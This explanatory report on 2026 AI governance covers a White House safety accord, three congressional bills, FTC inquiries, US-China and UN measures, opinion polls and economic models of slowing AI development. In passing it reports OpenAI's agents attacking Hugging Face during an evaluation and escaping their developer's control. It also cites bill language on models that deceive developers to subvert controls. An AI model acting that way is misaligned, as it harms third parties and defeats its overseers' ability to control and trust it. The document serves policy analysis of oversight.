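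The weak point is that the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If a company chose to review one in every thousand actions that its agents take, an auditor could confirm that it does so and give it a clean report, although a dangerous action would almost certainly be missed. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, written for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, Wheeler (2026) makes this criticism more generally, arguing that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

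| | White House commitments, 2023 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven companies at first, sixteen in the end | Six, including xAI, which had not signed in 2023, but not Amazon or Microsoft |
| Specificity | Eight promises on separate subjects, from stolen model weights to watermarks | Four layers of control that apply to whatever risks the company monitors |
| Verification | No auditor. The companies promised public reports on their models | An outside auditor, but no duty to publish the findings |
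| Enforcement | No penalties | No penalties |

The Accord is therefore stronger on verification inside companies but weaker on public disclosure. Wang and colleagues could score the 2023 commitments because companies had published enough information. Anyone trying the same with the Accord could find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but perhaps not what the auditor concluded.

Neither document specifies when a company should hold back a model. In 2023, GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* listed principles for release decisions among the notable omissions. The Accord's signatories promise to fix the problems they find, but they could do that after releasing a model.

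### Accepting responsibility, or marking their own work

Basu reports Sacks's view that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and that Trump deserved the credit. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) called the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions open. There is a decent case for this view. The companies understand their models better than any agency does, and they can change their controls in a week, while a regulation can take years. Getting Musk to sign the same document as OpenAI and Anthropic also has some value, because xAI had the least substantial safety framework of the American developers.

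Others thought the Accord let companies police themselves. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) pointed out that the Accord mentions no repercussions for companies that fail to comply, and that they can apparently choose their own evaluators. Amodei signed the Accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

The history of such promises supports the second reading. Companies kept their White House and Seoul commitments unevenly, and nobody was responsible for following up on either.

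The White House set up a task force, which formally adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On December 3 it met the six companies and agreed on deadlines for four goals of the Accord (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). Each company has until December 31 to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). There is still no penalty for missing any of these deadlines.

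Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators working in their offices, so they probably need to do little to meet the December deadline. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX and which the Future of Life Institute gave a failing grade in July, has more to do. Four weeks is also a short time to find an auditor who knows how to examine a frontier model, since only a handful of organisations have done it and several already work for Anthropic or OpenAI. A company in a hurry could meet the deadline by hiring a general consulting firm, without learning much from the audit.

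Nobody can enforce the companies' public agreement, but the administration does intervene directly. In June it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and it has a framework for testing new models before release. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not published this framework by mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covers or whether a participating company may also share its models with other governments. The companies still hardly dare to ignore the unpublished rules.

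### Three bills in Congress

The signatories of the Accord accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Congress had been trying all year to write such a law, with little progress. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

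By early December, three other bills had become the main proposals for frontier AI. The oldest was the FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license outside organisations to verify companies' safety work. Any developer that trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations would have to publish reports on its models and report incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue that had also spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the discussion site LessWrong. California's SB 53 applies its fullest requirements only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue,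 so the FRONTIER Act would have covered some laboratories that spend heavily but sell little.

The July bill also defined a "critical safety incident". *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) lists stolen model weights, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls. Deception counts only outside a designed evaluation. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so OpenAI could have argued that their deception did not count, but it would have struggled to deny losing control of them.

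Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version would have overridden state laws in three areas, and one of its supporters, Scott Peters, praised it for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The new version leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

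*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two newer ones, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan, a Democrat | Schiff, a Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
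| Approval before release | Not required, but the government could block a dangerous model | Required for every advanced model | The model must meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block it |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies, who test models before internal use as well as before release |
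| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to what the administration already does informally. Its main advantage over the present arrangement is that it would put the rules in statute, where companies could read them beforehand and challenge them in court. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

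The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position could seek damages without relying on older law. It is also the first bill to deal directly with the speed of development. CAISI, the government's testing body, could require companies to set and keep limits on how fast their models' abilities grow or on the resources used to develop them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research, which would be a much stricter measure than Amodei's waiting period between models.

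Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Eighteen months before the draft appeared, Anthropic had just released its first model under ASL-3 safeguards. The restricted releases, the break-ins and the calls for a slowdown all came later. The July version of FRONTIER set a shorter timetable, giving the regulator 180 days to write its main rules, including those for licensing the verifiers, though companies would then have needed some time to comply.

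None of the three bills will pass in its present form this year. Unfinished bills expire when the term of Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Conditions will be better then, because the Democrats won the midterm elections and will control Congress from January. The majority's leaders decide which bills reach the floor, and the eleven bills from the summer stalled at that step.

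The Democrats still can't legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and if Trump vetoes one, Congress can override him only with two-thirds of both houses. He has resisted new safety rules, and in December 2025 he asked Congress for a light national framework that would replace most state laws. All three bills would instead leave stronger state laws in force, and Republicans may well ask to change that in return for their votes. Maloy, a Republican, supports the SAFE AI Act, but it will need more Republican votes than hers.

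Even if a law passed over Trump's objections, his officials would enforce it until at least January 2029. The Commerce Secretary and the new regulator would decide when to block a model and how strict to be.

### The Federal Trade Commission

In October, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an inquiry it had opened that summer. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and the agency said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

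The FTC is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, and California's attorney general is suing OpenAI on similar grounds. The FTC's power could make the Accord partly enforceable, because a company that advertises an independent audit and never holds one would be making a false statement to the public.

This route has limits. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first act of deception. It usually negotiates an order that governs the company's conduct for years, and seeks penalties if the company violates it. Such an order can require regular outside assessments. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. But the agency acts after something has gone wrong, and it has no particular expertise in biological weapons or runaway agents. If the FTC punishes a company for breaking a promise,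 lawyers will also advise other companies to promise less, as seems to have happened with the safety frameworks that companies wrote for SB 53.

The subpoena to OpenAI and the demands to other companies make it less likely that Anthropic's quarrel with the administration partly motivated the inquiry, but they do not rule that out.

### Paris, the United Nations and Beijing

Other governments also acted, mostly without the United States. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

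Three years earlier, 28 countries, including the United States and China, had signed the Bletchley Declaration. The Paris Call is more practical, because a shared alert could help another company fix the same weakness in its defences. But far fewer governments back it, and it is weaker on limits than the Seoul commitments of 2024, in which companies at least promised to define risks they would not accept. Google and Meta are unlikely to have stayed away because of outside testing, since both had agreed at the White House six weeks earlier to accept outside auditors.

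On November 23 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. He can't compel them to, and his term ends in December 2026, so a successor would have to see it through. The timetable is also very ambitious. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in 1953, but the International Atomic Energy Agency didn't open until 1957, after both superpowers had agreed to it. The United States has shown no comparable interest in an agency for AI, though Sam Altman has said he would prefer an inspectorate of that kind to the alternatives.

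By the end of November, the United States and China had agreed on a smaller measure, to set up a hotline for reporting dangerous AI incidents. In September, TechSpot was still describing mutual warnings about such incidents as a proposal. Neither side has to slow its AI development, admit inspectors or reveal how its models work, which is probably why they could agree.

If a swarm of American AI agents broke into a Chinese company, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack by the American government, and a quick explanation over a hotline could prevent retaliation. But officials in Washington would have to know about the break-in first. OpenAI took ten days to realise that the agents attacking Hugging Face in July were its own. No federal law now requires a company in that position to tell the government, and California's law usually allows 15 days.

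## Concern among the public, AI experts and investors since 2023

By late 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The increase in their concern since 2023 is harder to measure because pollsters keep changing their questions. Our World in Data (2026) lists two repeated YouGov surveys among the few sources that allow comparisons over time. Pew and Gallup have also each repeated a general question about AI.

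| Answer given by US adults | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | – | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years (Pew) | – | – | – | 64% | – | 71% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | – | – | 46% in April, 43% in November | 36% | – | – |

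The first row comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*. Nearly all of the increase in concern happened between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread. The figure hardly moved over the next three years, while the companies wrote their safety frameworks and then weakened some of them. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), opinion softened after 2023 and then returned almost to its earlier level.

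The latest Pew survey in this series (3,488 adults, June 2026) and Gallup's survey (3,270 adults, May) both came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Quinnipiac University asked Americans before and after the attack whether they expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In March 55 percent did, and in September 53 percent did. The attack evidently did not change that answer, though people can fear runaway agents without expecting AI to harm their own daily lives. Concern about speed does seem to have grown. Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, reports that a larger share than before of the adults Pew surveyed, 5,273 of them in October, worried that AI was moving too fast.

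Opinion in some groups has also changed more than the national averages show. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 30 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2026. Young adults used to be less worried about AI than the country as a whole and are now more worried.

Since 2023, concern that AI could end the human race has risen among liberals but barely changed among conservatives. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults that April how concerned they were about this possibility. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent. President Trump's embrace of the industry may have alarmed liberals and reassured conservatives, but the figures can't show the cause. YouGov's trends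 are more useful than its exact levels because anyone can join its panel, whereas Pew and Gallup recruit theirs at random.

### American opinion in late 2026

The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. Most of the rest thought the pace was about right. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think AI was developing too quickly, by 76 percent to 54 percent.

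That 64 percent seems fairly solid. Pew Research Center had asked a similar question in February but let people answer that they were not sure, and 16 percent did. According to *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 63 percent still chose "too quickly", while only 2 percent chose "too slowly". People without a firm opinion apparently tend to choose answers other than "too quickly" if they have to pick one.

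Quinnipiac found in September that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. They may, but someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could reasonably be concerned too. A few months earlier, only 27 percent of registered voters told pollsters for the magazine The Argument that AI was likely to cause human extinction.

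*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll, found that 52 percent of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous agents. Eighty-six percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 47 percent chose to slow down and 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

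Roser compared five surveys from 2026, all with randomly recruited samples, and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. The size of the gap depends a lot on the wording. For example, two of the pollsters, Quinnipiac and Gallup, asked whether AI does more harm or more good, but only Gallup offered "equal amounts" as an answer.

| | More harm | More good | Equal amounts | Harm answers per good answer |
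|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026, 1,397 adults | 55% | 34% | Not offered | 1.6 |
| Gallup, May 2026, 3,270 adults | 39% | 9% | 52% | 4.3 |

When Gallup offered a middle answer, the share of optimists was far smaller than in Quinnipiac's poll, while the share of pessimists fell much less. An advocate for the industry could cite Quinnipiac's finding that a third of Americans expect AI to do more good than harm, and a critic could cite Gallup's finding that fewer than one in ten do. The middle answer probably explains most of the difference, though Quinnipiac also asked by telephone about people's own lives, while Gallup asked online about society.

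### Other countries

Public concern jumped in Britain as well as the United States in 2023. YouGov (2023) recorded a ten-point rise that year in the share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival.

In a 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35 percent of Americans considered AI's current effect on society negative and 10 percent positive, with most calling it mixed. Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern it named the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026: *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

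In April 2023, YouGov found that 63 percent of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37 percent of those who never used them. Using AI may make people more aware of what it can do, or the early users may have been the people who read most about AI, including the open letters that appeared that spring. Either way, AI companies can't count on people becoming less afraid as they get used to the products.

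### Worry without priority

Many people who fear AI do not treat it as a political issue. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, which ran from May 29 to June 3, 2026, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, adds that 25 percent of all voters expected extinction and did not rank AI among those issues. So only about

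$$27 - 25 = 2$$

percent of voters both expected extinction and gave AI priority. The other 4 of the 6 percent who gave it priority must have had other reasons, perhaps jobs or data centres. These numbers are small and rounded, but they suggest that even the voters who care most about AI are mostly not voting on catastrophic risk.

The rest of the voters may still care about extinction, but think it is likely only in the distant future or that no candidate can do anything about it. AP-NORC found some support for the second explanation, as 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. Another 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent the Republicans, so neither party had much of an advantage to campaign on.

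There is little sign that AI influenced many votes in the November 2026 midterms. In the AP Voter Poll, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026). All other issues combined accounted for roughly three in ten. The poll surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

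AI could still have mattered in particular races. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that data centres had become prominent in several major contests. But someone who votes against a data centre because of electricity bills is not voting for safety testing. The political funds on both sides also make individual races hard to interpret, since a candidate may win because of the money rather than the issue.

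### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers have a different weakness in that most of the people invited don't respond. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). About 15 percent of those contacted responded. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5 percent. When the question specified that people had become unable to control AI, the median was 10 percent.

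An earlier survey in the same series, from 2022, produced the famous claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traced the claim in *Do half of AI researchers believe that there's a 10% chance AI will kill us all?* (2023). The organisers invited 4,271 people, and 738 (17 percent) replied. Only 162 received and answered the relevant question, so half was 81 people, or about 2 percent of those invited.

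The much larger 2023 survey gave similar medians, so a small sample was not the main problem. People who worry about AI may still have been more willing to answer. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this bias by revealing little about the subject in their invitations, but 85 percent of the people invited did not respond, so nobody can rule it out.

Critics also doubt that researchers can forecast such things, and the answers on timing lend some support to that doubt. One group of respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and its combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. Another group estimated when machines could fully take over every occupation, and its forecast was 2116. Since an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks, the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had not thought the questions through.

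The change in the first forecast is more informative. The 2022 survey had put the same milestone at 2060, and about a year later the forecast was 13 years earlier. The later survey is now old for such a fast-moving field, and it was done before the break-ins of 2026, so it doesn't show what researchers have thought since then. The employees' letter from that summer is more recent, but its signatories chose to sign, so it doesn't show how common their view is.

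The researchers surveyed in 2023 were divided on how fast AI should progress. About 35 percent said progress slower than the current rate would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38 percent said faster progress would. Pew surveyed 1,013 American AI experts in 2024 and found that 56 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, compared with 17 percent of ordinary adults. Many experts build AI for a living, so they know more about it but also have a reason to favor it. Their optimism is compatible with the 5 percent median, because a person can expect a good outcome and still see a serious chance of disaster.

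### Company filings and Anthropic's prospectus

American law requires listed companies to tell investors about the main risks to their business. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 12 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material risk from AI in 2023, and 72 percent in 2025. The most common worry was reputational damage, followed by cybersecurity. A bank that fears its chatbot will give customers bad advice counts towards the 72 percent, so the increase mostly reflects how many companies had started to use AI. Lawyers also read each other's filings, and leaving out a risk that several competitors mention looks careless.

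Anthropic went much further in the prospectus for its November 2026 share offering, where it warned investors of catastrophic or existential risk from AI. Few companies have told prospective shareholders that their industry's product might end civilisation. But a prudent lawyer would include this warning even if the executives thought the danger remote, because a company can be liable to investors for leaving out an important risk, even innocently, and is unlikely to get into trouble for listing too many.

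The warning therefore shows that Anthropic considered the danger relevant to investors, but not how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Statements the company had no legal reason to make, such as Dario Amodei's signature on the extinction statement in 2023, are better evidence of what it believes, as are sacrifices such as delaying its next training run.

Anthropic expressed doubt in a system card that its newest model met the company's threshold for automated AI research, but a day later it stated in a filing for the offering that it had met the threshold. Legal pressure may also help explain the difference. Companies can mislead investors by describing something as only a possibility when it has already happened, so in a filing it is safer to declare a threshold crossed too early than too late. In a safety document, however, an early declaration can bring extra duties.

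Investors bought the shares despite the warning. They may not have believed it, but even those who did had little reason to pay less. Suppose that a catastrophe with probability $p$ would make every investment worthless, and that Anthropic's shares would otherwise be worth $A$ and some other company's $B$. Their relative expected value is

$$\frac{(1-p)A}{(1-p)B} = \frac{A}{B},$$

so the catastrophe makes no difference to which share is the better buy. An investor has more reason to worry about smaller disasters that would hurt Anthropic alone, such as a lawsuit over a break-in or another government order to withdraw a model.

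## The arguments over speed and safety

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but the polls don't show what they would give up to slow it down. A slowdown would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei began his September essay on pacing with his father, who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects, delaying it will mean that other people die of diseases that could have been cured in time.

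### What a year of delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing, and compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If superintelligence raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, those alive today would live longer on average even if building it had a 97 percent chance of killing everyone.

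That figure comes from a comparison between building superintelligence now and never building it. The company leaders who called for a slowdown in 2026 wanted only to delay it, so the relevant comparison is between building it now and building it later.

Let $p$ be the chance that AI built now kills everyone, and $r$ the amount by which a year's delay lowers that chance. Let $d$ be the share of people who die during the year and whom AI would have saved. Count the benefit of safe AI to everyone alive today as 1, and the value of all later generations' lives as $W$. Building now is then worth $(1-p)(1+W)$, and building a year later is worth $(1-p+r)(1-d+W)$. The delay is worthwhile if

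$$r > \frac{(1-p)\,d}{1-d+W}.$$

About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year, or 170,000 people a day. Suppose that AI would have saved all of them, an assumption that strongly favors the case for speed, and that $p$ is 20 percent.

| Weight on later generations, compared with people alive today | Risk a year's delay must remove |
|---|---|
| None ($W=0$) | 0.6 percentage points |
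| Equal ($W=1$) | 0.3 points |
| Nine times as much ($W=9$) | 0.06 points |
| Ninety-nine times as much ($W=99$) | 0.006 points |

Even someone who cares only about people alive today should accept a year's delay if it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 19.4 percent. Someone who gives great weight to later generations should accept the same delay for almost any reduction in risk, because those generations would lose everything in a catastrophe and very little from the delay.

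But waiting can bring other dangers. If the extra year carried a 0.1 percent chance of an unrelated catastrophe that AI would have prevented, the delay would have to reduce risk by roughly another 0.08 percentage points to be worthwhile, whatever the value of $W$. People who care most about the distant future should therefore worry less about late cures than about what else might go wrong during the delay.

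How much later generations matter is a value judgement. The other quantities are matters of fact, though nobody knows $p$ or $r$ with any precision.

Bostrom also calculates how long to wait, counting only people alive today. If $m_0$ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, $m_1$ the rate after it, and $s$ the rate at which safety research reduces the risk, the best wait in years is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{s}\ln\!\left(\frac{p\,(m_0+s)}{m_0-m_1}\right).$$

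With a risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a delay of about eight months. He sets the annual death rate, $m_0$, at 2.5 percent, which fits an average remaining life of 40 years but is more than three times the share of people who actually die each year. With a rate of 0.75 percent, the formula gives about eleven years, or somewhat less if it accounts for people aging during the delay. His case for short delays therefore depends heavily on the death rate he assumes.

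In many of the cases he considers, he favours moving quickly until the technology exists, then pausing for months or a few years before its full release while researchers study the finished system.

Bostrom adds that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from speed, so a policy that prioritises the worst off should favour shorter delays. Not all older people agree. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, fears that an AI catastrophe could kill him before he turns 65, and calls the case for accelerating "abhorrent".

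### Growth, longer lives and extinction

Lives are only part of what delay costs, since AI could also make people much richer. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction faster growth can justify. In his simplest model it makes sense to keep using AI as long as

$$\delta \times v < g,$$

where $g$ is the yearly growth that AI brings, $\delta$ is the yearly chance that it ends the human race, and $v$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts $v$ at about 6 for an average American today.

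In Jones's example, AI brings growth of 10 percent a year. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, the cost is $6 \times 1 = 6$ percent of consumption, which is less than the growth, so people should use AI. If the risk is 2 percent, the cost is 12 percent, which is more than the growth, and they should stop at once. Jones made up both risks as illustrations, and nobody can measure the real risk precisely enough to tell 1 percent from 2.

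As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. When to stop depends on how quickly this happens. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, a common assumption in economics, people facing the 1 percent risk should continue for 40 years. They would end up about 55 times richer, if they survived a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, at a rate many economists consider more realistic, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 percent richer and would have faced a total extinction risk of 4 percent.

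The answer changes again if AI helps people live longer. In a second model, Jones calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting in return for AI. The figures below assume the faster fall in the value of consumption.

| What AI brings | Lifespans stay the same | Life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10 percent a year instead of 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
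| Unlimited consumption at once | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Unlimited consumption at once, with much more weight on the future | 3.1% | 91.2% |

Unlimited wealth justifies little more risk than fast growth does, because a person can enjoy only so much wealth. Longer lives justify much more risk. When longer lives are at stake, giving more weight to the future also makes people more willing to accept risk, because every later generation would live longer too.

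This result differs from the earlier one, in which concern for later generations favoured delay, because Jones compares using AI with never using it. If people never use it, every later generation misses out on longer lives, but if they wait a year, hardly any later generation does. His 91 percent is therefore not an argument against a short delay, and he notes that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further.

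Jones also makes a value judgement that many people would reject. He treats a 10 percent chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases.

### What the time is for

If a year of delay has to remove only a fraction of a percentage point of risk, the main question is whether safety research can achieve that. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's judgements to build a scenario in which a year-long pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, far more than required. But both percentages are the forecasters' estimates, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

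Gan calculates whether a regulator in the scenario could cap the monthly risk of catastrophe while limiting the delay to a year. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule can do both. If it is at least 69 percent as productive, one policy works. Under it, the company spends a year using all its computing power for safety research and then resumes its original schedule. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the company can repeat its old research programme with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and keep the rest on safety.

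Amodei believes that giving researchers an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He dismisses the idea of a pause in 2023 because that year's models could not act coherently by themselves or deceive anyone seriously, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

The people who asked for a pause in 2023 can answer that they also wanted time to build institutions, which takes years however capable the models are. The European Union took five years to go from proposing its AI Act to being able to fine a frontier developer. Auditors could have used GPT-4 to start developing standards for their work, even if researchers could have learned little about deception from studying it.

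Bostrom's best counterargument is that a pause can come too early. If it seems to achieve nothing, people may be less willing to pause later, when it would do more good. That is a real danger, but a six-month pause is a fairly modest experiment, and governments might also have learned from it how to run the next one.

Amodei's reasoning could also justify waiting too long. Researchers will probably learn more from next year's models than from this year's, so a company can always find a reason to put off slowing down. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the risk comes in the last three months of an 18-month period. A company that waited for the most informative model would have little time left to use what it learned.

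### If China does not slow down

Delay could also increase the danger. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, a less careful developer might build the most powerful systems first, or an authoritarian government might control them. In the earlier formula, $r$ would then be negative, and the delay would not be worthwhile however much weight later generations received.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long a leading country could pause AI development without losing its lead. In its scenario, the follower is six months behind but would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. This is because 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from learning from the leader's advances, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. The leader would therefore keep its lead through a pause of a few months. These numbers come largely from forecasters'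 judgements rather than measurements of American and Chinese laboratories.

How a country slows down also matters. In the same scenario, a rule requiring companies to do their research with older models lowers the leader's own risk but raises the world's. The rule delays the leader mostly near the end, when the follower can catch up with very capable systems of its own. Amodei's proposed waiting period between models is a rule of this kind, though Gan did not test a wait of 60 to 90 days.

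One reply to the argument about rivals is that both countries could slow down together and check on each other. Each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips, and companies would train large models only in audited data centres. Such an agreement would last only as long as each country could detect secret progress and respond in time. Gan finds that this gets harder during a pause because both sides keep adding chips, so a country that started cheating could pull ahead faster.

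| Conditions in Gan's example | How long an agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 18.9 months |
| Both sides also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It fails from the start |

An agreement between the United States and China could gain the year or two that Amodei wants, but it would probably not last long enough for the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed. So far the two countries have agreed only on a hotline.

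Export controls on chips are another way to gain time, and they do not need China's consent. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of twelve. Amodei supports three bills on chip exports, according to Mowshowitz, who agrees with him that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. But if the United States tries to hold China back, it may find it harder to persuade China to admit inspectors.

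Open-weight models, which anyone can download, weaken both replies. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but neither they nor customs officers can recall a model once people have copied it. Chip controls can still slow the training of later models. And if developers of open-weight models learn as much from the leading companies as Gan's follower does, they too would slow down when the leaders did.

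The arguments depend on questions of fact, such as how quickly China would catch up and whether inspectors could detect cheating. They also depend on how bad it would be for China to lead, which is partly a question of values. Someone who considers a world dominated by an authoritarian government almost as bad as extinction can reasonably accept more risk of an accident than someone who thinks people could eventually recover from such a world.

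### Who should set the pace

David Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture is one of several hostile responses to Amodei's proposed law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published in the conservative magazine National Review, describes "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" for his proposals. That is a little one-sided, since OpenAI's leaders proposed joint limits on the same day as his latest essay.

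Sacks has reason to be suspicious, since Anthropic already pays for the kind of testing it wants the law to require, and a start-up could not match its spending. But companies that want to capture a regulator usually ask for protection from lawsuits and from stricter state laws, and Amodei opposes both. Congress could also exempt small developers from the costliest rules. Anthropic's interest in the rules is a reason to examine them closely, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

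Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares Sacks's suspicion but draws the opposite conclusion. He wants the government to regulate AI companies more aggressively and give their chief executives less say in the rules. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic went public two months later, and announced its six-week training delay only eleven days after that.

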